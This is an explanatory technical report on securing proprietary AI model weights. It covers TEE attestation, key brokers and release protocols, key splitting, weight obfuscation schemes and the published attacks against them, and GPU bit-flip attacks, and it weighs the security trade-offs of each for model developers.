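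A confidential GPU must be paired with a confidential virtual machine, according to Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026). The processor decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU, so if it did this in ordinary memory, the operator could copy them first. For AI chips that have no TEE of their own, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) describe connecting the chip to a TEE on the processor instead.

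### How a machine proves what it is running

Attestation replaces the operator's unverified claim to be using a TEE with measurements that the hardware signs. A measurement is a digest of a piece of software, taken before that software starts.

In a measured start-up, each component measures the next one before handing over control. The processor or its security firmware makes the first measurement, so the operator's software never gets a chance to run unmeasured. Intel's TDX has several registers that can combine many measurements into one value:

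new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ digest of the next component)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values end to end, and SHA-384 is a hash function related to SHA-256 that produces a longer digest. If a customer alters the operating system's kernel, the register takes on an unexpected value before the altered kernel runs. The kernel can add further measurements, but restoring the approved value would require finding an input with a chosen digest, which nobody knows how to do.

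The processor signs the measurements, together with details such as its firmware version, using an attestation key. Intel or AMD issues certificates that connect this key to a genuine chip. The GPU produces its own signed report, and NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key. A verifier then compares the evidence with reference values, which come from different places:

| Part of the machine | What the evidence covers | Whose certificate backs it | Where the reference values come from |
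|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Firmware version, and whether debugging is on | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD |
| Virtual machine | Start-up firmware, kernel, drivers, model server and settings | Intel or AMD | The developer, who recorded them when building the software |
| GPU | Firmware, driver version, and whether debugging is on | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

Intel's Trust Authority checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns a single signed token with both results. In Intel's sample token for a machine with Blackwell GPUs, the entry for each GPU shows that debugging is off, that the firmware and driver match NVIDIA's reference values, and that the certificates are still valid. The key broker can then apply its rules to the token without examining the raw evidence.

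All of this depends on the chip makers, who design the TEE, certify its keys, publish many of the reference values and often run the verifier. When CENSUS, a security company, examined attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, it used Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services along with open-source tools.

### NVIDIA's design for a customer's own servers

In June 2026 NVIDIA updated *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference design for developers delivering a secret model to a customer's data centre. The design keeps the customer's prompts on the customer's site and prevents the customer from reading the developer's weights.

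The developer first builds a complete disk image for the confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, this image contains only the model server, the attestation software, the start-up logic and a few supporting parts. Nobody can log in to it. The developer signs the image, records its measurements and encrypts the weights. The encrypted weights can be inside the image, on separate storage, or on a server that the virtual machine fetches them from after starting.

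NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out what happens next:

1. The developer puts the model's key and the rules for releasing it into a key-management system, which can be on the customer's premises.
2. The customer's staff, or a company they hire, switch on the confidential modes of the processor and GPU and launch the developer's image.
3. The verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
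4. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU. The signed evidence includes the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the developer's rules.
6. The key broker confirms who is asking and that the verifier approved the evidence, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

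Until step 6, the customer has only encrypted weights. After that, the readable weights and the key exist only inside the TEEs. An employee like the one who leaked Mistral's Miqu model would have no readable file to post.

Each check in the exchange stops a different trick:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The evidence contains the new nonce | The customer records the evidence from one proper launch and replays it after changing the software |
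| The certificates lead to a known chip maker | The customer writes a program that imitates a TEE and signs its own evidence |
| The firmware is an approved version | The customer installs old firmware with a known flaw and uses the flaw to get into the TEE |
| Debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode | The operator reads the weights with ordinary administrative tools |
| The software measurement matches | The customer adds a line to the start-up script that saves the decrypted weights to disk |
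| Nobody has revoked the certificates | Someone signs false evidence with a key from a chip that is known to be compromised |

The firmware check became important in February 2025, when Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. This meant an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine that relied on SEV-SNP, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. AMD released a fix, but it only helps a model developer if the verifier rejects machines that lack it.

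In Intel's sample token, the certificate behind each GPU's report expires on the last day of the year 9999. Revocation therefore matters for GPUs, because trust in a GPU lasts until NVIDIA withdraws it.

Even with a nonce, a customer could capture the model's key by placing an unprotected computer between the broker and an approved machine. The computer would request a nonce from the broker, pass it to the approved machine, and return that machine's genuine evidence. If the broker replied with the unencrypted key, the computer could read it. To prevent this, the approved machine creates a key pair inside its TEE and includes the public key in the signed evidence. The broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so the computer in the middle can't decrypt it.

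### Who controls the rules?

The broker's rules are as sensitive as the key, because anyone who can add a measurement to the approved list can approve an image that copies the weights. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of the design that uses products from the security company Fortanix, in which the developer controls the rules for the model's key and the customer controls the machines. This division needs particular care if the key-management system is in the customer's building, because the system's administrators may work for the customer.

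A key broker can also run without useful rules. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes two ready-made profiles for a broker. The "permissive" profile allows all requests for the broker's secrets, while the "restricted" profile, which Red Hat recommends for production, enforces specific rules. A developer who knew only that a customer had installed a key broker would not know which profile it used.

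NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* specifies tests in which the machine must not receive the key. The testers launch an unapproved image, switch off the GPU's confidential mode, let the reference data expire, and try to gain access through debugging tools. They also change the number of virtual processors, which is part of the approved configuration. They can use a harmless test key for the case that should succeed, so a mistake doesn't expose the model.

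According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design doesn't protect the weights against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, a flaw in the model server, side channels or a physical attack. A measurement identifies the model server but can't show that it is free of bugs. If a specially written request could make the server output its weights, every machine running the approved image would have that bug. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as a pattern in encrypted memory, from which an attacker can work out a secret. Unmitigated Risk's timeline records a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through a side channel.

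The customer also takes a risk, because it runs an image that handles confidential prompts and that its own staff can't inspect. NVIDIA says some customers may want a source-code review or an outside audit. The customer still controls the network, so it can limit where the virtual machine sends data.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's design leaves each developer and customer to agree on how to write down the conditions a machine must meet before it can decrypt a model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs the manifest, which states these conditions, unlike the file lists in OpenSSF Model Signing.

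The exchange closely resembles NVIDIA's. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the protected software first asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The processor then signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a transport key, the kind of public key that defeats the computer in the middle. If the developer's conditions require GPU attestation, the GPU must also supply evidence. The broker checks whether the certificates and signatures are valid and unrevoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. It encrypts the model's key for that particular launch only if every check passes, and otherwise sends nothing.

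The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. This is easy for future launches, because the broker can refuse to send the key, but harder for a model that is already running.

The little evidence published for the standard so far comes from OPAQUE, which has a product to sell. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This suggests the software builds consistently, but it has little bearing on whether an attacker could get a key.

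Outsiders can't repeat the H100 run with the public demonstration, which runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 conformance checks at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), and all 91 pass. The checks test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence entirely, so a broker could pass every check and still accept a forged GPU report. A developer who wants to use the standard needs to test it on the hardware the customer will use.

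The release is a developer preview, so OPAQUE may still change it. If other companies adopt it, a developer could write one set of conditions for customers who use different brokers. Nothing published so far shows that any developer has protected a commercial model with it.

### What physical attacks do to key release

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location the same way, so the researchers could work out secret keys from the resulting patterns.

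Researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had used similar devices on the previous generation of memory a few weeks earlier.

The attack requires physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek noted. An outsider who breaks in over the internet lacks that access, and a technician at a large cloud company would have to tamper with a server without colleagues noticing. But NVIDIA's design is for servers that belong to the customer. The customer is the party the developer most wants to keep out, and can carry out the attack most easily because they can open the case whenever they like.

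SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider such attacks outside the protection they promise for their TEEs, and NVIDIA's design also excludes physical attacks. That position is consistent, but a developer might easily assume that "the host cannot see the weights" holds even when the host has physical access to the hardware.

Extracting an attestation key does far more damage than exposing one machine's secrets, because whoever holds the key can forge evidence on an ordinary computer. The forger signs the broker's new nonce to make the evidence fresh, copies the measurements from an approved machine, enters any firmware version, and includes their own transport key. The certificate is genuine, and nobody has revoked it because nobody knows about the theft. The broker then sends the model's key to a machine with no protection.

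GPU attestation doesn't protect the developer in this case. The researchers used extracted keys to run GPU workloads outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. Based on Intel's explanation of why a GPU isn't a complete TEE, this probably worked because the GPU can show that it is genuine, but the broker relies on the processor's evidence to know what software is using the GPU.

OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks, according to Help Net Security. A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically identical to one made by the chip, so nobody could tell them apart even with a better manifest.

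A developer can still make a stolen key less useful by having the broker accept only processors that the developer has listed. The attacker then has to extract a key from one of those. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key from any of them will work, including one in a second-hand server that the attacker bought for the purpose. The list works best when the listed servers are in a building with guards, cameras and locked cabinets, so the developer still has to trust the people who run the building. That may be acceptable if they work for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it is less so if the customer owns both the building and the server.

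TEEs are probably still worth using, even without any guarantee about physical attacks. They help against other realistic threats, such as a dishonest remote administrator or an employee who wants to post the weights on a message board. But a developer whose model would be worth millions to the customer's government has to assume that someone will spend the $1,000 on a physical attack.

### When the broker is down

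A machine that can't reach the broker can't start the model. NVIDIA's tests require the software to stop with an error during an outage of the key-management system, rather than find another way to proceed. A model that is already running has its key and weights in memory, so it can usually continue until it restarts.

The broker may depend on other services. Intel's Trust Authority uses NVIDIA's service to check the GPU evidence, and if that service is slow or unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token. If the delay is long, the nonce may expire and the machine has to start again. Intel recommends that software retry automatically. It also recommends registering for an access key to NVIDIA's service, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one.

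If a launch needs k services, each working a fraction a of the time and failing independently, then

share of the time a launch can succeed = aᵏ

If each service were available 99.9% of the time (an invented figure), one service would be down for almost nine hours a year. If starting a server required all three, no server could start for about 26 hours a year. Operators of a fleet that rarely restarts might not notice. A power cut would be worse because every server would need its key at once, and the power cut may also have stopped a broker in the same building.

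Customers with no internet connection can still use the design if the key-management system is on site and they store NVIDIA's reference values in advance. Intel also offers a local verifier that avoids a request to NVIDIA's verification service at each launch, but it still gets its reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA.

Stored data can become outdated, however. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate on Monday and an isolated site imports new data once a month, the site's verifier could accept that GPU for another four weeks. A shorter validity period for the stored data would reduce this delay, but a late delivery of new data would then prevent the customer from restarting its model.

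### When the software changes

Every update to the virtual machine's kernel, drivers or model server changes its measurements. The verifier cannot distinguish a security fix from an attack, so the key stays locked until someone approves the new values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore asks developers to record and approve the new measurements first. Updates to the server's own firmware or hypervisor, which the customer's staff handle, can also change the evidence or affect how the GPU's confidential mode works.

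This makes urgent repairs slower. If a serious kernel flaw becomes public, the customer can't install the fix until the developer has built and tested a new image and registered its measurements. Until then, the customer can run the flawed version or nothing. Staff can't bypass this in an emergency. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the operator can relaunch or replace a failed virtual machine, but if the repair alters anything measured, the broker stops releasing the key until someone reviews and approves the change.

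NVIDIA advises keeping the measurements needed to return to the previous version after an update, which is sensible when the new version might crash. But if the update fixed a security flaw, a customer who wants the weights could launch the old image on purpose and exploit the flaw. The old image would still be approved because it is genuine and its measurements are still on the list. The developer should therefore keep the old measurements only until the new version has proved stable, and remove them at once if the old version has a flaw that could expose the weights.

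### Stopping a model that is already running

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft on controlling what AI systems release, points out that attestation happens when a session or a piece of software starts. A successful attestation at 9 a.m. doesn't show that the developer still wants the model to run at noon.

In NVIDIA's tests, when the developer disables a model's key, decryption fails at the next start, so a customer whose licence has ended could keep using the model by not restarting the server. This is still better for the developer than handing over a key, because the customer never had a readable copy and a crash, a power cut or a necessary update will eventually end the model's use.

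A developer who can't wait for that could build a lease into the image. The software inside the TEE would contact the broker every hour and erase the weights and the key if the broker refused to renew the lease or if it ran out. The customer couldn't remove this code, because that would change the measurements and the broker would never send the key. The customer could block the network connection, but then the lease would expire. The software would also need a clock that the operator can't turn back.

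The length of the lease is a compromise between quick withdrawal and tolerance of outages. If the software renews every hour, the figures are:

| Length of lease | Longest the customer can run the model after withdrawal | Broker outage that every server will survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 days and 23 hours |

The middle column applies when the developer withdraws access just after a renewal and the customer immediately disconnects. The last column applies when the outage begins just before a renewal is due. A hospital using a model in patient care would probably insist on days, whereas a developer worried about theft would prefer hours.

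A lease only works on software running inside the TEE. Someone who obtained the model's key with forged evidence can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer and run them with different software that need not contact the broker again.

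## Can a model be split so that no single part is enough to run it?

A key broker normally holds the complete key to a model, so one dishonest administrator can leak the model. A developer can prevent this by splitting the key among several holders. It can also split or disguise the weights, so that a thief who copies one part gets a model that works badly. Key splitting has a mathematical proof of secrecy, but most practical ways of disguising weights do not, and researchers have broken many of them.

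### Sharing a key among three holders

The standard method for splitting a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The developer chooses a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the key and gives each holder one other point on it. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but one holder can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

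Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The developer picks a slope from 0 to 16 at random, in this case 5, and computes the shares from

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 5 |

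Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. Half of that is 5, so they find the same slope and secret.

From one share, holder 1 learns only that the secret and the slope add up to 12. If the secret is 0, the slope is 12. If the secret is 1, the slope is 11, and so on through all 17 possible secrets, each of which fits exactly one slope. The developer was equally likely to pick any slope, so every secret is still equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. The developer must allow a slope of 0, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 12 as the secret.

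A real key is 256 bits long, so the developer uses a prime much larger than 17. Each share is then about as long as the key. To require three holders instead of two, the developer uses a curve with two random coefficients instead of a line with one.

If each of the three holders had an independent 1% chance of leaking their share in a year (an invented figure), the chance of two or more leaks would be about 0.03%. The developer can also lose any one share without losing the key. It could split the weights this way too, but each share of the 140-gigabyte example model would be 140 gigabytes, so encrypting the model and splitting only the key takes far less storage.

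The holders still have to combine their shares of the key on a machine to use it, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key. Three companies could each run a broker that holds one share and sends it only to an approved machine, so that no single broker's staff could open the model. But forged attestation evidence would probably get past all three brokers' checks, since they would be checking the same signatures.

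### Detecting a false share

Shamir's basic scheme can't detect a false share. If holder 3 hands in 6 instead of 5, holders 1 and 3 calculate a secret of 15 and can't tell from the arithmetic that it is wrong.

If the secret is the key to an encrypted model, authenticated encryption will reveal that a share is false, because the wrong key makes the tag check fail. Two holders can't tell which of their shares is false, but all three can test the key from each pair. The pairs give 7, 15 and 5, and only 7, from holders 1 and 2, opens the file, so holder 3's share must be false. Without an encrypted file to test, they would need a fourth share. They could then identify the false share because every pair of the three correct ones would give the same key.

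More simply, the developer can sign each share together with its holder's number. The software that combines the shares can then reject a false share immediately and identify who supplied it.

This doesn't protect the holders from a developer who gives them inconsistent shares. Paul Feldman's 1987 scheme does, by publishing scrambled versions of the secret and the slope so that each holder can check their own share. But anyone who could unscramble the secret would have the key, and the scrambling relies on the older kind of public-key mathematics, so signed shares are safer for a key that must stay secret for many years.

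### Sharing the weights between two machines

A similar idea works for running a model. To share a weight of 7 between two machines without either learning it, a developer can give one machine 10 and the other 14, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. If the input is 3, each machine multiplies its number by 3. The results are 30 and 42, or 13 and 8 modulo 17. These add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17, which matches the weight times the input, 7 × 3, modulo 17.

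*VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to smart-home devices. A security camera with a weak processor sends masked weights to two more powerful devices, such as a games console and a PC, and combines their answers so that the masks cancel. The method works only for multiplication and addition, so the camera must collect the results after each layer and do the other steps itself. Even so, with various combinations of protections switched on, the system took 28% to 83% less time than the camera alone.

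With whole numbers and a uniformly random mask, each machine's portion reveals nothing, as in Shamir's scheme. Models normally use floating-point numbers (numbers with a limited count of significant digits), for which no such perfect mask exists. If the masks range up to k times the spread of the weights, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a masked value gives away which of two candidates it hides with a probability of at most

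2 / (2k + 1)

For k = 10 that is about 10%, and for k = 1,000 it is 0.1%. Larger masks hide more but leave fewer digits for the weights. In a test on an image model, masking the weights had no noticeable effect on accuracy until k reached about 10,000. When the camera also masked the user's images, accuracy began to drop between k = 10 and k = 100.

A machine can also return a wrong answer, much like a false share. The camera can catch this by repeating some of the calculations. Suppose a machine falsifies 50 of a layer's 1,000 results in each round, and the camera checks ten at random. The camera has about a 60% chance of missing the fraud in one round, but only about a 0.6% chance of missing it in all of ten rounds.

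VeriSplit assumes that the two machines don't cooperate, because a customer who owned both could add the portions together. The camera also starts with the complete model, so the design protects the weights from the helpers but not from someone who breaks into the camera.

### NNSplitter

Most other attempts run nearly all the computation on one untrusted processor. The developer puts a small part of the model in a TEE and hides or disguises enough of the rest to make it useless alone. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach, because TEEs have often lacked the memory and speed to run a whole language model, and newer hardware that might be able to is still hard to get.

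An early example is *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for image classifiers. It changes a few hundred carefully chosen weights so that the public part performs badly, and keeps the corrections in the TEE. In one model with 11 million weights, changing 275 of them reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories. Changing 275 randomly chosen weights reduced it only to 91%.

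The corrections take up very little space. NNSplitter changes only weights that were originally close to one value, so the TEE can store that value once, plus the position of each changed weight. For 300 changed weights, it stores 301 numbers. As the model runs, the TEE uses these numbers to correct each layer's output, and the authorised user gets nearly the original accuracy.

A thief still has more than 99.9% of the original weights. When Zhou and colleagues retrained one damaged model on 10% of the training data, as a thief might, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 48.8%, compared with 92.4% for the original. They considered this a success for the defence. A later attack on language models and an image model, described below, did much better with a tenth as much data.

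### KeyObf

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed KeyObf in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. KeyObf combines a disguised model with a separate credential for each user, and it needs no TEE.

KeyObf shrinks the numbers at one point in the model and restores them at a later one. For example, it might multiply a layer's weights by 0.25 and multiply the result by 4 at a later step. It then splits the 4 into 0.2 × 20, puts the 0.2 in the model and gives the 20, called a key factor, only to authorised users. Without the key factor, the signal at that point is 20 times too weak. KeyObf does this in ten places, with a separate key factor for each channel (one of the parallel outputs of a layer). It also gives the model's operations meaningless names, adds dummy connections, and moves the weights from the model file into the program that runs it.

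The developer authorises a user as follows:

1. It derives a user key from its own master key, a random value for the model, and the user's identifier.
2. It encrypts the key factors with the user key, using AES-GCM. The result is the user's credential. The credential also names the user, the model and the version, and includes a digest of the model package.
3. It sends the user key over a secure channel. The credential can travel as an ordinary file.
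4. When the user runs the model, the software recomputes the digest, decrypts the credential and applies the key factors. If the key is wrong or anything doesn't match, it stops.

All users receive the same model, so adding a customer requires only a new key and credential.

Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six small image classifiers, using a standard set of pictures in 100 categories:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, authorised user | Time, original | Time, protected |
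|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 70.80% | 70.79% | 125 ms | 196 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.29% | 74.29% | 310 ms | 375 ms |
| ResNet20 | 68.83% | 68.77% | 119 ms | 243 ms |
| ResNet32 | 70.14% | 70.15% | 174 ms | 381 ms |
| ResNet44 | 71.66% | 71.62% | 231 ms | 520 ms |
| ResNet56 | 72.61% | 72.63% | 294 ms | 633 ms |

Authorised users lose almost no accuracy, but the model takes 88% longer to run on average. Nearly all of the extra time comes from the disguise, as the key factors add only 1.3 milliseconds.

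An unauthorised user gets no answer. If someone disables the check, the model runs without the key factors and gives what the paper calls "invalid output", but the paper reports no accuracy figure for this case. The best indication of how the model performs without the correct factors comes from a test in which a simulated attacker searched for ResNet56's key factors, using 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 guesses. With one factor for each of the ten places, the search succeeded in all three trials. With all 352 separate factors, the recovered model averaged 1.9% accuracy, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

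That result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack. A tool that inspects a model while it runs still extracted 48.9% of the weights. Song and colleagues didn't test what a thief could do by retraining the disguised model or comparing it with a related public one. Key factors only rescale channels, a disguise that other researchers have defeated.

Authorised users are also a risk because their credentials all contain the same key factors. One user who extracts those factors from memory could unlock the model for everyone. Song and colleagues assume that users won't share their keys or credentials, and they leave revocation to future work.

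### Attacks on partly protected models

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of keeping part of a model in a TEE. DarkneTZ hid the last layer, Serdab the first four, and Magnitude the largest 1% of the weights. SOTER hid a random fifth of the layers and rescaled the others. ShadowNet hid the simple steps between layers and disguised the large multiplications. None of the five stopped a thief with a related public model and a small amount of data from building a copy almost as accurate as one made from a completely unprotected model. The paper also found no reliable rule for how much to hide, because the right amount varied with the model and the data.

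Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, then examined disguises for language models. Most of these rearrange the columns of a weight matrix or multiply each column by a secret number. Their attack defeated all five schemes they tested. They proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also adds a secret pattern to every column. Against ArrowCloak, a thief using the attack did little better than one who had never seen the weights.

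A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak using only the disguised weights and the public model the developer had started from. On three classification tasks, the recovered models gave the same answer as the originals 94% to 99.5% of the time. The attack took less than 12 seconds for one language model.

ArrowCloak's apparent security proof has a gap, as Liu and colleagues point out. Its designers argued that breaking it amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a hard problem on which some post-quantum cryptography relies. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a similar form, which proves little because an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one.

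In September 2026, a different group, Zhou, Li and colleagues, published a more general attack called Collapse in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They tested it on the disguises used by five schemes, including NNSplitter and ArrowCloak. The recovered models averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected weights and 62.5% for a thief who couldn't see the weights at all. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported that its scheme, one of the five, gave thieves no advantage over a fully hidden model.

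Three of these studies express the thief's accuracy as a multiple of what the thief could achieve if the TEE hid the whole model:

| Study | Schemes attacked | Against the schemes | With no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER, ShadowNet | 3.76 to 3.92 times | 4.24 times |
| Wang and colleagues | Five lightweight disguises | 1.67 times | 1.70 times |
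| Zhou and colleagues | NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | 1.45 times | 1.46 times |

By this measure, none of the schemes reduced a thief's gain by more than about 15% compared with unprotected weights. The Collapse tests reproduced only how each scheme treats the weight matrices, not the complete products. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, though there is no evidence that larger models would be safer.

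### Why a public base model helps the thief

All these attacks assume that the developer fine-tuned a public model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a thief who downloads the public model already has weights close to the fine-tuned ones. A column the developer has moved and rescaled still resembles its public counterpart more than any other column. A thief missing a few hundred weights could also use the public ones as a first guess.

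A small amount of training data helps the thief repair the remaining errors. For one of the language tasks in the Collapse study, 1% of the training data is about 3,900 examples, which a licensed customer could collect by asking the protected model questions and saving its answers.

Thieves couldn't make this comparison if the developer had trained its model from scratch and never published a related one. That should make a disguise harder to undo, but NNSplitter's retraining test had no public base model either, and the thief still recovered much of the accuracy. Encryption isn't vulnerable to the comparison, because properly encrypted weights look random even to someone who has the public model.

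In TEESlice, a design by Zhang and colleagues, the developer leaves the public model unchanged and unhidden, trains small private additions to it, and keeps all of the additions in the TEE. In their tests, this gave as much protection as keeping the whole model in the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes that hid only part of the model.

### How much protection does a drop in accuracy give?

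If a model scores 10% without its missing part, the stolen file is of little use as it stands, but the score doesn't measure how much work a thief would need to do to repair it. With encryption, the developer can at least estimate how much computation the best known attack requires, and for AES with a 256-bit key, that is far more than any attacker could perform.

A disguised model can also work with keys that are only approximately right. When Song and colleagues changed all of ResNet56's key factors by the same percentage, the model kept at least 90% of its normal accuracy with errors of up to about 3% in one layout and 20% in another. A thief can therefore search for approximate values by checking whether each guess improves the model. This search doesn't work against encryption, because a 256-bit key with one wrong bit fails to decrypt the weights and gives no sign that the other 255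 bits are right.

In return, a disguised model can run on ordinary hardware without the processor holding the original weights, whereas an encrypted model has to be decrypted first. Running a whole model inside a processor's TEE also avoids exposing it but can be very slow. Xiong and colleagues measured a 112-fold increase in response time, compared with 1.49-fold for LoRO. The larger slowdown may make a product unusable on a phone or a camera.

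Strengthening the disguise tends to eliminate this advantage. Liu and colleagues strengthened ArrowCloak until the model they recovered agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance, but the TEE then had to do about as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected multiplications itself. With half as much arithmetic in the TEE, agreement was still 74%. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same pattern across existing schemes, where those with security guarantees are slow and the efficient ones are insecure.

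The Collapse paper proposes a new disguise with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. It reduced the paper's own attack to 62.2%, no better than an attack without access to the weights. However, the paper doesn't test the disguise against an attack designed for it, and ArrowCloak looked just as good when it was new. The paper doesn't claim that the disguise is secure in general.

Disguising a phone model may be enough if a competitor could build the same model for little more than the cost of stealing it. A developer with a more valuable model should encrypt it and, if its customers have the hardware, run all of it inside TEEs.

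## What protects the weights once they are loaded?

A file check can't detect changes made between the check and loading, or later changes to the copy in memory, which the server may use for weeks. That copy is also a target for theft because it is unencrypted on an ordinary server.

### Between the check and the load

Many programs map Safetensors files instead of reading them into memory, which makes it awkward to apply the earlier remedy of computing the digest while reading the file. The operating system fetches each part of a mapped file from disk when the program needs it, and if memory runs short, it may drop a part and fetch it again later. A program could therefore compute a correct digest through the mapping and later receive different bytes if the file on disk has changed.

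A loader can avoid this by checking and using a private copy, but it loses some of the speed of mapping. Linux offers an alternative, fs-verity, which makes a file read-only and checks each block against a stored tree of digests whenever the system reads it from disk. The server must still confirm that the tree's top digest matches the expected one, since an administrator could replace the whole file.

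| When the check runs | Change while the file sits on disk | Change just before loading | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after download | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| In a separate program before start-up | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| On the copy the server is about to use | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Every time the chip reads the weights | Detected | Detected | Detected |

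The check in the last row is slow with ordinary digests because most language models read nearly all their weights to produce each token, and computing SHA-256 over the 140-gigabyte example model takes about 70 seconds.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that reads some rows of memory rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory since 2014. The attacker's program doesn't need permission to write to the memory it changes.

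The harm depends on which bit flips. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size, and fraction bits that set its exact value. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) ranks the expected damage in BF16, a common 16-bit format, as smallest for fraction bits and largest for exponent bits. FP16, another 16-bit format, behaves similarly. In FP16, a weight of 0.5 changes as follows:

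| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce such bit flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They then flipped bits in five image classifiers with FP16 weights. One flip in the highest exponent bit of a single weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing at random among 1,000 categories. A second flip of the same kind cut it to 0.02%. Two flips in fraction bits changed each model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

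These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each damaging a different weight, so they don't show what a typical flip does. Still, with one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research that used bit flips to plant backdoors, though their own attack only made the models useless.

Error correction stopped this attack. The A6000 can store extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. Turning error correction on slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, and many operators leave it off.

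Error correction no longer fully protects the weights. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. The figure was about 378,000 on the RTX A5000, the most vulnerable of the four cards successfully attacked. With so many flips, some fall in the same 16 bytes. If three do, the hardware may mistake them for a single error and, in trying to correct it, produce another wrong value.

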